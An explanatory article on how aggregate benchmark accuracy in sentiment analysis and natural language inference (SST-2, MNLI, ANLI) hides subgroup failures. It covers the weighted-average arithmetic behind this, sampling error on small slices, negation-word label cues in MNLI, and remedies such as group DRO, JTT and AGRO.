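# Subgroup performance gaps in sentiment analysis and natural language inference benchmarks

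## The two tasks, their benchmarks and the models tested

Sentiment classification is the task of deciding whether a text expresses a favourable or an unfavourable opinion. One version of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, correctly classifies 92.7% of the sentences in a standard test. But *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reports that this version classified 84.8% of simple sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" as negative.

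RoBERTa, a successor to BERT that scores two points higher on the same test, made that mistake in only 7.2% of cases. A user choosing between the two models could not have predicted this difference from their headline scores. Those scores measure aggregate accuracy, the share of all test examples that a model labels correctly, which can stay high while accuracy on a subgroup falls sharply. A subgroup may be sentences containing a negation, texts from one genre, or texts by one group of writers. Much of the evidence for such gaps comes from sentiment classification and natural language inference, in which a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another. Both tasks have large public benchmarks, on which models were already close to human scores by 2019.

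### The Stanford Sentiment Treebank

The usual sentiment benchmark began as 10,662 snippets from film reviews on the Rotten Tomatoes website, half labelled positive and half negative according to the review each came from. Socher, Perelygin and colleagues (2013), in *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*, relabelled the collection by how readers judged the text itself. They ran the snippets through a parser, a program that breaks sentences into nested grammatical phrases, which produced 11,855 sentences and 215,154 distinct phrases. Three crowdworkers rated each phrase on a 25-position slider from very negative to very positive. Most workers used only a handful of positions, so the team merged the ratings into five classes, with neutral in the middle.

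The phrase labels are meant to teach a model how sentiment changes as words combine. In "not very good", the word "good" is positive, "very good" is more positive, and the whole phrase is negative. Among whole sentences, one labeled very negative reads "All prints of this film should be sent to and buried on Pluto", and one labeled very positive praises "a kickass, dense sci-fi action thriller hybrid". In *Sentiment analysis is not solved!*, Barnes, Øvrelid and Velldal (2019) list both among the sentences that all four of the classifiers they trained misclassified.

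Most papers use an easier, two-class version known as SST-2. Socher and colleagues also reported results for this version, which leaves out the 2,242 neutral sentences, about a fifth of the total, and merges the remaining classes into positive and negative. The best model of 2013 got 45.7% of sentences right with five classes and 85.4% with two. BERT, which passes 90% on SST-2, scored 53.0% on five classes when Barnes and colleagues trained it. Part of the difference comes from no longer having to tell "positive" from "very positive". The rest comes from dropping sentences that readers found balanced or flat, which are fairly common in real reviews. In *Beneath the Tip of the Iceberg*, Poria, Hazarika and colleagues (2020) already considered SST-2 saturated, meaning that scores had little room left to rise, and warned against concluding that sentiment analysis was solved.

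### SNLI, MNLI and ANLI

An item in natural language inference (NLI) consists of two texts, a premise and a hypothesis. The model takes the premise as true and decides whether the hypothesis must then be true (entailment), must be false (contradiction), or could be either (neutral).

*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), the first NLI dataset large enough for neural networks to do well on. The premises were captions of photographs. About 2,500 crowdworkers, who saw the captions but not the photographs, wrote three hypotheses for each caption: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one definitely false. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave "There are animals outdoors" as an example of entailment,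 "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" as neutral and "The pets are sitting on a couch" as a contradiction.

That contradiction holds only if both sentences are about the same dogs, which is part of the reason for using captions. Without a shared scene, a boat that sank in the Pacific and a boat that sank in the Atlantic may be two boats, and a careful annotator could defend either "contradiction" or "neutral". Four more workers judged each development and test pair to settle its label. The label chosen by at least three of the five people became the gold label, the one counted as correct. About 2% of the pairs had no such majority, and researchers exclude them from scoring. All five agreed on only 58% of pairs.

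Captions are short and concrete, and they rarely raise questions of time, belief or possibility. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) therefore repeated the procedure with premises from ten genres of American English to build the Multi-Genre NLI corpus (MultiNLI or MNLI), described in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*. The training data covers five genres: fiction, government documents, articles from the magazine *Slate*, telephone conversations and travel guides. The matched test set uses the same five, and the mismatched set uses the other five: the 9/11 Commission's report, face-to-face conversations, fundraising letters, non-fiction from Oxford University Press and popular writing on linguistics. A model that had learned only patterns specific to its training genres would do worse on the mismatched set, but the two scores are usually within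 about a point of each other.

One MNLI item for each label:

| Gold label | Genre | Premise | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 9/11 report | At 8:34, the Boston Center controller received a third transmission from American 11 | The Boston Center controller got a third transmission from American 11. |
| Neutral | *Slate* | I am a lacto-vegetarian. | I enjoy eating cheese too much to abstain from dairy. |
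| Contradiction | Face-to-face | Met my first girlfriend that way. | I didn't meet my first girlfriend until later. |

One annotator labelled the vegetarian pair an entailment, and one labelled the girlfriend pair neutral, but each pair's final label was the majority choice. The girlfriend pair also shows a habit among workers writing the data of negating a true sentence when they needed a false one. A model can learn to predict the label from "didn't" without using the premise.

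*Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) introduced ANLI, the successor to these datasets, in which crowdworkers wrote hypotheses to cause model errors. Each worker received a passage and a target label, and wrote hypotheses until the model predicted the wrong label or the worker ran out of tries. Other workers then checked that the target label was correct. The first round used BERT, and the second and third used sets of RoBERTa models trained on items from the earlier rounds. The passages come mostly from Wikipedia, and the third round adds news, fiction, speech transcripts and how-to guides.

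ANLI's development and test sets contain only items that the opponent model misclassified. A RoBERTa model trained on SNLI and MNLI scored 90.8% on matched MNLI items but 31.1% on ANLI, slightly worse than guessing among three labels. Training on ANLI as well raised its ANLI score to 53.7%. The 31.1% partly reflects how the test was built, because items selected from one model's errors will be hard for any similar model, and the BERT opponent scores exactly zero on its own round. The writers' success rate is a better measure of how often these models failed. Across the three rounds, 9.5% of the hypotheses they wrote caused model errors that at least two other people confirmed.

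The table shows how many items each dataset has for training a model, tuning it (the development set) and testing it.

| Dataset | Training | Development | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST, five classes | 8,544 | 1,101 | 2,210 |
| SST, two classes | 6,920 | 872 | 1,821 |
| SNLI | 550,152 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| MNLI (half matched, half mismatched outside training) | 392,702 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| ANLI (three rounds together) | 162,865 | 3,200 | 3,200 |

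### GLUE and the human baseline

SST-2 and MNLI owe much of their standing to GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), a suite of nine English tasks that Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) assembled from existing datasets. Research teams upload their predictions to a website, which scores them and ranks systems by their average score across the nine tasks. GLUE lists about 67,000 training items for SST-2, nearly ten times the number of training sentences in the 2013 split. Most of those items must be phrases, since the whole treebank has fewer than 12,000 sentences.

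The GLUE average rose from 70.0 at launch to 83.9 in May 2019, and for a while the field used it to measure progress. It is an average of averages, and Wang and colleagues saw the need for something finer. They supplied 1,100 handmade inference examples, tagged for phenomena such as double negation, so that researchers could see where a system goes wrong. These examples did not affect the ranking.

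To estimate human performance on GLUE, Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, drew 500 test items at random from almost every task and gave them to crowdworkers who had read brief instructions and practised on 20 examples. Five workers labelled each item, and the majority vote counted as the human answer. On SST-2, the vote agreed with the gold label 97.8% of the time, compared with 94.9% for the larger version of BERT. On MNLI, it agreed 92.0% of the time on the matched test set and 92.8% on the mismatched set, compared with 86.7% and 85.9% for BERT.

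Nangia and Bowman call their estimate conservative because the workers had little training. But in another way the estimate favors people, because on MNLI it compares one committee of five with a gold label that another committee of five produced. A single MNLI annotator agrees with the gold label only 88.7% of the time, even though that annotator's own vote helped to decide it. A model that scores 90% on MNLI therefore beats the typical annotator but not the committee. With a sample of only 500 items, chance alone can move a score of 92% by about two points either way. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) raises similar objections to SuperGLUE, the harder suite that followed GLUE, where some human scores are based on 100 items per task.

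### Fine-tuned encoders and prompted language models

The evidence on subgroups covers two kinds of model, which learn the task in different ways. A fine-tuned encoder such as BERT or RoBERTa first trains on a large body of unlabelled text. Researchers then add a small output layer that gives one score per label, and train the whole network further on the benchmark's own training set. By test time, the model has seen hundreds of thousands of items by the same crowdworkers who wrote the test items, so it can learn their conventions and any label cues they left. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis, 2026) reports MNLI scores of 86.7% for the larger BERT, 90.2% for RoBERTa and 91.1% for DeBERTa, a later refinement. T5, which also trains on the benchmark but writes out its answer as text, reached 92.2%, level with the human vote.

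A prompted language model gets the task as an instruction, with few or no examples. For NLI, the prompt may contain the premise, the hypothesis and a request to answer with one of three words. The experimenter takes as the answer either the word the model writes or the one it gives the highest probability. Prompts have no standard wording. One of the prompts in *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers* (2026) casts the model as an expert on film reviews and asks whether an annotator's label for a review is true or false.

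Developers of large language models have mostly stopped publishing scores on these benchmarks. Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Inference*, found that among the papers announcing major models only GPT-3's had reported an NLI result. Current figures therefore come from academic studies. The fullest set for NLI is that of Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, who tested eight prompted models without examples, alongside fine-tuned RoBERTa:

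| Model | MNLI, matched (%) | ANLI, mean of three rounds (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned (base size for MNLI, large for ANLI) | 87.8 | 56.1 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3 | 61.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9 | 75.2 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8 | 51.4 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5 | 71.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7 | 63.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2 | 57.7 |
| Grok 4.7 (reasons before answering; 400 items per task) | 71.8 | 77.9 |
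| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2 | 55.6 |

On MNLI, the best prompted models score about the same as an encoder design from 2019, and several well-known ones score far lower. These scores are not good evidence of weak inference, since Grok 4.7 has the best ANLI score in the table and nearly the worst MNLI score. All eight prompted models also got between 93% and 100% right on new items that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis commissioned, although those items were easier because the researchers kept only the ones whose human labels matched the intended label. A likelier explanation is that MNLI's workers applied the "neutral" label in their own way, which an encoder learns from 392,702 examples and a prompted model must approximate without them. Some of the errors also come from overusing one label. Muse Glimmer gave the same answer to 63% of the MNLI items, though the three labels are about equally common.

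Prompted language models and fine-tuned encoders now perform similarly on sentiment, too. On a three-class test in Nepali, *NEPSEE* (2026) found no significant difference between Claude Opus 5.5, prompted without examples, and an encoder fine-tuned for the task. On SST-2, *Enhancing Sentiment Classification and Irony Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) reports 91% for a GPT model and 85% for a Gemini model with a basic prompt. Adding a few examples to the prompt raised these scores to 93% and 91%, and the best prompt raised Gemini's to 95%, about the same as fine-tuned RoBERTa in 2020. With the basic prompt, Gemini recognised 99% of the negative sentences but only 72% of the positive ones.

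## What a slice is and how an average hides it

A slice, or subgroup, is a subset of a test set whose examples share a stated property, such as a sentence containing "not", a premise taken from a telephone call, or the gold label "neutral". People must be able to check the property without running the model. Otherwise, "the examples the model gets wrong" would count as a slice, and every imperfect model would score zero on it. The gap is the aggregate accuracy minus the accuracy on the slice.

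Some researchers use "slice" more loosely. In *Robustness Gym*, a testing toolkit from Goel, Rajani and colleagues (2021), a slice is any collection of examples built for evaluation, including edited and newly written ones. This is convenient for software, but it puts scores that support quite different conclusions side by side.

### Four things that go by the name

A natural subset consists of unaltered test examples, such as the reviews under 50 words in a collection of film reviews. Accuracy on the subset directly estimates how the model does on that part of the original distribution. It does not explain a low score, because short reviews may also differ from long ones in tone, topic or the mix of labels. If a construction hardly ever occurs in the benchmark, its natural subset will also contain almost no examples on which to measure accuracy.

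A label-by-attribute group is a natural subset defined partly by its gold label, such as "entailment items whose hypothesis contains a negation word". Researchers use these groups when they suspect that a model treats the attribute as a sign of one label. Suppose a model answers "contradiction" whenever an item contains the word "never". If most items with "never" are contradictions, the model scores well on the slice as a whole, but its accuracy is 100% on the contradiction items and 0% on the entailment and neutral items. A low score on the entailment group could also occur because the model rarely answers "entailment" on any item, so the fair comparison is with entailment items that lack the word. Nobody can sort new texts into these groups without knowing their correct labels.

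A perturbed copy of a test set changes every example in the same way, for instance by adding typing errors. Comparing the altered items with their originals isolates the effect of the change. *TextFlint* (Gui, Wang and colleagues, 2021) applied several such changes to MNLI. The smaller version of BERT fell from 85.1% to 55.7% when the change swapped in antonyms, and from 83.0% to 49.2% when it required reasoning about numbers. These drops are large, but the altered items are not in the benchmark, and the size of a drop doesn't show how often such texts occur. An edit can also make the gold label wrong. Gui and colleagues had people rate samples of the altered texts for plausibility and grammar, but neither rating checks the label. In an adversarial attack, software uses the model's predictions to choose the edits, so the result reflects the most damaging edits it could find rather than typical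 ones.

A challenge set contains examples that people or programs wrote to test one weakness. The sentences about the plane that "would be awful, but it wasn't" are one case. Another is the set of pairs Gui and colleagues generated in which premise and hypothesis share most of their words, such as "The judges heard the actors resigned" and "The judges heard the actors". BERT got 62.7% of those pairs right, but there is no original score to compare that with. Researchers can write as many challenge examples as they need to establish that a model lacks an ability, but they can't use them to measure how much the weakness lowers the model's score on the original distribution, where such sentences may be very rare.

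In one case study, Goel and colleagues tested Salesforce's commercial sentiment system on three of these kinds of data. Performance fell by up to 18% on subsets about particular topics, by 6% on copies with typos and paraphrases, and by 5% on an outside public dataset. Only the 18% drop was measured on part of the company's own test data.

### The aggregate as a weighted average

Natural subsets, including label-by-attribute groups, have an exact relation to the headline score. Divide a test set of n examples into slices so that every example falls into exactly one. If slice k has nₖ examples and the model gets cₖ of them right, the aggregate accuracy is the sum of all the cₖ divided by n. Each term cₖ/n equals (nₖ/n) × (cₖ/nₖ), which is the slice's share of the test set times the accuracy on the slice. Writing A for aggregate accuracy, w for a share and a for an accuracy:

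A = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + …

A slice affects the aggregate in proportion to its share of the test set. If accuracy drops by 30 points on a slice that makes up a tenth of the test set, the aggregate falls by three points. If the slice makes up a hundredth, the aggregate falls by 0.3 points, which is too small to notice given the usual difference between two training runs.

The same formula gives the lowest accuracy that a high aggregate allows. Take one slice with share w and accuracy a, and let b be the accuracy on everything else. Then A = wa + (1 − w)b, and so a = (A − (1 − w)b)/w. For a fixed aggregate, a is lowest when b is highest, and b cannot exceed 1. Since a cannot be negative either:

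lowest possible a = the larger of 0 and (A − (1 − w))/w

If a model's overall accuracy is 0.95 and a slice makes up 0.10 of the test set, accuracy on the slice could be as low as (0.95 − 0.90)/0.10 = 0.50. In a test of 1,000 sentences, the model makes 50 errors, and all 50 could fall among the 100 sentences in the slice. If a slice's share of the test set is no larger than the overall error rate, the model could fail on every example in it.

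| Aggregate accuracy | Slice is 50% of the test set | 20% | 10% | 5% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 95% | 90% | 75% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 98% | 96% | 90% | 80% | 60% | 0% |

*Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) defines a model's worst-case performance as its average loss on the worst-off subpopulation that makes up at least a given share of the data. If a subpopulation can be any set of examples and the loss counts errors, this definition reduces to the formula above. If only a few attributes can define a subpopulation, such as the length of the text or the age of the writer, the worst case is usually milder, because examples with the same attributes include both right and wrong answers. The paper also shows how to set the worst acceptable performance and find the smallest share at which every subpopulation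 is sure to meet it. For a model with 95% aggregate accuracy and a requirement of 90%, the formula above gives a share of one half, so the aggregate alone doesn't guarantee 90% accuracy on any smaller slice.

Errors are rarely as concentrated as the formula allows, but a trained model can come close. BiasedSST is a version of SST-2 in which "so" and a comma have been added to the start of some sentences. According to *Modeling the Q-Diversity in a Min-max Play Game for Robust Optimization* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2023), the addition appears in 95% of the negative training reviews and 5% of the positive ones. The reviews form four groups, according to their label and whether they have the addition. *Modeling the Second Player in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2021) reports that standard training, which minimizes the average error over all training examples, reached 95.09% accuracy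 on average and 2.15% on the worst group. A classifier that used only the opening "so" would score exactly 95% on data with these proportions, so the average is about what one would expect from a model that had learned little else.

### The six groups of MNLI

BiasedSST is artificial, since researchers planted the word. In MNLI the crowdworkers created a similar pattern without meaning to. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, divided MNLI into six groups, one for each combination of the three labels with the presence or absence of a negation word in the hypothesis. Their negation words are "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing". Rudner, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the GAP*, give the number of examples in each group:

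| Group | Training examples | Share of training set | Test examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction, no negation word | 57,498 | 27.89% | 34,597 |
| Contradiction, negation word | 11,158 | 5.41% | 6,655 |
| Entailment, no negation word | 67,376 | 32.68% | 40,496 |
| Entailment, negation word | 1,521 | 0.74% | 886 |
| Neutral, no negation word | 66,630 | 32.32% | 39,930 |
| Neutral, negation word | 1,992 | 0.97% | 1,148 |
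| Total | 206,175 | 100% | 123,712 |

Of the 14,671 training examples with a negation word, 11,158 (76%) are contradictions, compared with 30% of the examples without one. A model that answers "contradiction" whenever it finds one of the four words will therefore be right on about three-quarters of those examples.

The mistake would barely lower the average accuracy, because entailment items with a negation word make up only 0.74% of the data. Neutral items with a negation word add another 0.97%. A model that got both groups entirely wrong and everything else right would still score 98.3%, well above the 92% that Nangia and Bowman measured for people. This is why Sagawa and colleagues report both the average and the worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on whichever of the six groups a model does worst on.

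The groups are defined by a list of four words, which only roughly captures negation. The contradiction "I didn't meet my first girlfriend until later" counts as having no negation word, because "didn't" is not on the list. A hypothesis about the postal service costing citizens "almost nothing" counts as having one, as does "it's better than nothing". A low score on one of these groups is evidence about the four words, and only indirect evidence about how a model handles negation in general.

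The shares in the table also describe MNLI, not English in general. Rudner and colleagues represent the training data as a weighted mixture of groups, and the data a model is later used on as a mixture of the same groups with different, unknown weights. This change in weights can change overall accuracy even if accuracy within each group stays the same. The earlier model, for example, scored 95% overall, with 50% on a tenth of the data and 100% on the rest. If the difficult group made up three-tenths of what users write, overall accuracy would fall to 85%.

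For negation, the weights probably do change in that direction. Hossain, Chinnappa and Blanco (2022), in *An Analysis of Negation in Natural Language Understanding Corpora*, examined eight popular datasets and found fewer negations than in general-purpose English. A reader could ignore many of these negations and still choose the right label. Models trained on these datasets did substantially worse on examples with negation, especially when the negation mattered to the answer.

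### Why the choice of slice matters

Looking only at broad natural subsets of MNLI would reveal few problems. Gui and colleagues divided the mismatched set, whose genres are absent from training, in several ways. They grouped examples by fluency, or how predictable the text is to a language model, and by whether the text contains pronouns for men or for women.

| Slice of MNLI, mismatched | BERT, base (%) | RoBERTa, large (%) | Mean of eight models (%) |
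|---|---|---|---|
| Most fluent fifth | 84.94 | 89.73 | 86.87 |
| Least fluent fifth | 83.17 | 89.32 | 86.27 |
| Shortest fifth | 86.11 | 90.54 | 88.14 |
| Longest fifth | 82.51 | 88.82 | 85.29 |
| Contains a negation | 85.62 | 91.65 | 88.33 |
| Contains a question | 82.14 | 88.18 | 85.36 |
| Pronouns for men | 83.00 | 89.43 | 85.96 |
| Pronouns for women | 86.21 | 89.61 | 87.95 |

BERT's scores on its best and worst slices differ by about four points, but its accuracy dropped by 29 to 34 points on perturbed copies of the same benchmark. Negation looks like a strength because all eight models scored higher on it than on questions, and Gui and colleagues conclude that models handle negation better than questions.

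If the negation slice has the same mix of labels as the examples that Sagawa and colleagues counted in their six groups, about 76% of it is contradictions. By the formula for the lowest possible accuracy, applied to this slice instead of the whole test set, a model that got all the contradictions right could score 85.62% on the slice while getting only 40% of the other items right. The good score is therefore equally compatible with reading negation correctly and with treating a negation word as a sign of contradiction. Only accuracy broken down by label can distinguish the two.

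Combining attributes can have a similar effect. Li and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts doses of the blood thinner warfarin. Its errors varied far more across combinations of age and race than across either attribute alone.

### Sampling error on a small slice

Finer slices have fewer examples, so chance affects their scores more. If a model gets a proportion a of n examples right, the standard error of that proportion is √(a(1 − a)/n), and the usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. With 50 examples and 80% accuracy, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/50), or 5.7 percentage points, and the interval extends about 11 points either way. A model that scores 80% on such a slice could therefore have a true accuracy of 70% or 90% on texts of that kind.

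The usual 95% interval is slightly too narrow for small slices. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests with known true accuracies and found that with 100 examples, the interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. When a model gets every example right, the interval has zero width, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty. They recommend the Wilson interval, an older formula that works better on small samples, or a simple Bayesian interval. The Wilson interval runs from 67% to 89% for 40 correct answers out of 50, and from 84% to 100% for 20 out of 20. Bowyer and colleagues add that the interval for a slice must be based on the number of examples in that slice, even when the whole benchmark is large.

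This limit is serious for SST-2 because GLUE does not release the test labels. A researcher working from GLUE's files has to take slices from the 872-sentence development set. The margins below use the simple formula and assume 80% accuracy.

| Share of the SST-2 development set | Sentences | 95% margin, in points either way |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 872 | 2.7 |
| 20% | 174 | 5.9 |
| 10% | 87 | 8.4 |
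| 5% | 44 | 11.8 |
| 2% | 17 | 19.0 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many examples. Measuring accuracy on a slice to within two points would take about 1,540 sentences, more than the development set contains. SST-2 is small even for comparing models on the full test set. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) estimated in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* that on its 1,821 test sentences, a new model would have to beat the best existing one by about one point to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, while papers claimed an average improvement of 0.57 points.

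Small samples also exaggerate the gaps that researchers report. Suppose a model's accuracy is 93% overall but its true accuracy on some construction is 88%, a gap of five points. With 44 examples, the observed gap must reach about eight points to pass the usual significance test. Researchers who detect the gap will therefore overstate it, and those who miss it may never mention it. Card and colleagues describe this as a general hazard of underpowered experiments, which have too little data to detect the effect being studied. Testing many slices makes the problem worse, because a few will score low by chance.

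The same arithmetic applies to differences between MNLI slices. A fifth of the mismatched set is about 1,970 items, and the difference between two slices of that size has a margin of error of about 2.3 points. BERT scores 3.6 points higher on short texts than on long ones, which is more than the margin. It scores only 1.8 points higher on fluent texts than on less fluent ones, so that difference could be chance.

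Accuracy on entailment examples with a negation word is harder to measure. At 0.74% of the data, they would make up only about 70 of the roughly 9,800 items in one of MNLI's official test sets, which gives a margin of error of nine points at 80% accuracy. The public leaderboard also does not report scores by group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore pooled the training and development data, shuffled them, and kept 50% for training, 20% for validation and 30% for testing. Their test set had 886 examples of the rare group, which brought the margin below three points.

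## Label cues in the hypothesis: negation words in MNLI

MNLI's workers often wrote a false hypothesis by negating a true one, so words such as "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" are concentrated in the contradictions. A true hypothesis rarely needs them because it can usually paraphrase part of the premise. Researchers call such traces of the writing process annotation artefacts. A model can use them as label cues, predicting the label from these surface features without comparing the hypothesis with the premise.

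Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, measured the strength of these cues by giving a simple text classifier only the hypotheses. The task requires both sentences, so this classifier should do no better than always choosing the most common label, which would score about 35% on MNLI. It scored 53% on MNLI and 67% on SNLI. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained hypothesis-only classifiers on ten inference datasets and significantly beat the most-common-label baseline on six. They proposed comparing every new inference model with a version of itself that sees only hypotheses.

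A common score for a single cue word is pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label)) ]

A PMI of zero means the word and the label are unrelated. For example, we can calculate PMI from the counts in MNLI's six groups by treating the four negation words as one. These words appear in 7.1% of the training hypotheses, and a third of all items are contradictions. If the two were unrelated, 2.4% of items would be contradictions with a negation word. The actual figure is 5.4%, which is 2.3 times as high and gives a PMI of 0.83 with natural logarithms. For entailment, the ratio is 0.31 and the PMI is −1.17.

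A hypothesis-only classifier can also divide a test set into "easy" items, which it labels correctly without seeing the premise, and "hard" items, which it gets wrong. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis trained such a classifier, which labelled 54.3% of MNLI's items correctly, and used it to split the results of OLMo 3 32B. Prompted without examples, the model scored 93.6% on the easy items and 87.4% on the hard ones. The split is rough, because the classifier got some easy items right by luck and some hard items contain cues that a better classifier would find.

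A dataset can contain label cues that a given model does not rely on. *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) trained BERT and RoBERTa models on complete MNLI pairs, then tested them without the premises. Both scored between 35% and 36%, the same as always choosing the most common label, while an older type of network reached 45%. The paper concludes that the newer models do not exploit the artefacts. However, a model would get the same score if it gave one fixed answer whenever the premise was missing, and these models saw nothing like a missing premise in training. A fairer test keeps the premise and uses items where the cue points to the wrong label.

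### Accuracy by label under standard training

Sagawa and colleagues ran that test with their six groups, one for each combination of label and negation. They first trained BERT in the standard way for 20 epochs, or passes through the training data. By the end, it classified at least 99.9% of the training items correctly in every group. Its test accuracy was 82.5% on average and 65.7% on the worst group, a gap of 16.8 points.

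The worst group was almost certainly entailment with a negation word. Sagawa and colleagues report a standard error of 1.6 points for the worst group's score in a similar run. An error of that size fits the 886 test items that are entailments with a negation word, and is too large for any other group.

Accuracy on the whole negation slice, which is mostly contradictions, could easily have hidden this. With 65.7% accuracy on the other negation items, BERT would need just under 88% on the contradictions for its accuracy on the slice to match its overall average of 82.5%. Any higher score on the contradictions would make negation look like a strength, as it did in TextFlint's results.

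Chen, Kruengkrai and Yamagishi (2022), in *Outlier-Aware Training for Improving Group Accuracy Disparities*, report accuracy on all six groups. They use a longer list of 17 negation words, including "not", "only" and "failed". The figures below come from a BERT model they trained with a partial remedy, described later, so the differences between groups are probably smaller than under standard training.

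| Gold label | No negation word (%) | Negation word (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 82.8 | 91.9 | +9.1 |
| Entailment | 82.6 | 79.5 | −3.1 |
| Neutral | 81.2 | 75.5 | −5.7 |

When the hypothesis contains a negation word, accuracy rises by nine points if the correct label is "contradiction" and falls for the other two labels. A model that uses negation words as evidence of contradiction would produce this pattern. If negation only made sentences harder to understand, accuracy should fall for all three labels.

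### Training for the worst group

The rarest groups have almost no influence on standard training. Sagawa and colleagues therefore used group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which minimizes the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

minimize over θ: the largest of L₁(θ), L₂(θ), …, L₆(θ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters and L₁ to L₆ for its average losses on the six groups. A weighted average cannot exceed its largest term, so a model with a low worst-group loss also has a low loss on any mixture of the six groups. This is useful when the mixture in future data is unknown.

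The training program keeps a weight for each group, and the weights sum to one. When a group's loss is high, its weight grows, so its examples have more effect on the next update to the model. The weighting adds less than 5% to the training time. Training requires a group label for every example, but using the finished model does not.

At first, group DRO barely helped. After 20 epochs, the model's worst-group accuracy was 99% on the training set but only 66.4% on the test set. Once a model fits every training example, the loss is close to zero in all six groups, so minimizing the largest group loss can't improve the model much further. The model has fit the rare training examples without learning to generalize well from them.

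The remedy was to stop after three epochs, before the model could fit everything.

| Training of BERT on MNLI | Worst group, training (%) | Worst group, test (%) | Average, test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 20 epochs | 99.9 | 65.7 | 82.5 |
| Group DRO, 20 epochs | 99.0 | 66.4 | 82.0 |
| Standard, 3 epochs | 78.6 | 66.0 | 82.8 |
| Group DRO, 3 epochs | 83.3 | 77.7 | 81.4 |

A model that cannot fit all its training data will get some examples wrong. Standard training leaves these errors in the rare groups, where they add little to the average loss, while group DRO spreads them more evenly. The gain of almost 12 points also shows that bad labels and unusually difficult sentences did not cause most of the original gap, since both methods used the same data.

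Two simpler remedies failed on MNLI. A stronger penalty on large parameter values, which worked well on image datasets, did not help BERT. Sampling equally often from each group gave 64.8% accuracy on the worst group, slightly below standard training. Equal sampling gives each group a fixed weight, which can overemphasise a small group at the expense of others, whereas group DRO adjusts its weights as the losses change. Sagawa and colleagues also proved that some set of fixed weights can always match group DRO when the loss is convex (roughly, bowl-shaped). They constructed an example where no fixed weights can match it when the loss is non-convex, as it is for neural networks.

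Group DRO's average accuracy was 1.4 points lower. On a test set of 123,712 items, that means about 1,700 more errors overall, despite about 100 fewer in the smallest group. Group DRO is therefore the worse choice on data like MNLI if all errors count equally. It would be more accurate overall if entailments with a negation word made up at least about 11% of the texts and the other five groups kept their present proportions relative to one another.

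### Methods that need fewer group labels

Group DRO also depends on someone naming the right groups. *AGRO* (Paranjape, Dasigi and colleagues, 2022) applied it to DeBERTa with the negation groups. Accuracy rose from 75.8% to 84.2% on negation items where the cue misleads, but did not improve on a different weak spot involving overlap between premise and hypothesis.

Several later methods try to find the difficult examples automatically. Just Train Twice (JTT), which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2021, trains a model in the standard way, collects the training examples it gets wrong, and trains a second model with extra weight on them. These errors tend to include items where the cue points to the wrong label, but also mislabelled items, which JTT then emphasises. Chen and colleagues therefore removed errors that lay unusually far from other examples in the model's internal representation.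 They chose their settings on a fact-checking dataset and used no group labels from MNLI.

AGRO needs no group labels at all. A second network sorts the training examples into groups to maximize the worst group's loss, while the classifier is trained to reduce that loss. The groups change as the classifier improves.

| Study and model | Method | Group labels used? | Worst or negation group (%) | Average (%) |
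|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, BERT | Standard | No | 72.0 | 84.9 |
| | JTT | Not from MNLI | 75.5 | 83.0 |
| | JTT without outliers | Not from MNLI | 77.3 | 83.0 |
| Paranjape and colleagues, DeBERTa | Standard | No | 75.8 | 87.0 |
| | JTT | No | 71.9 | 79.6 |
| | AGRO | No | 82.3 | 85.3 |
| | Group DRO | Yes | 84.2 | 84.8 |

Only rows from the same study are comparable, because the studies use different models, and Chen and colleagues also use their own word list and split of the data. AGRO came within two points of group DRO without using information about negation. JTT helped in one study and hurt in the other, probably because its users must choose when to stop training and how much extra weight to give some examples, and without group labels it is hard to tell which choices help the worst group. GEORGE, which guesses the groups by clustering examples, improved from 54%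 to 76% on the known negation group when Paranjape and colleagues selected its final model by accuracy on that group. Much of the success of a method that trains without group labels may therefore still come from labels on a smaller validation set.

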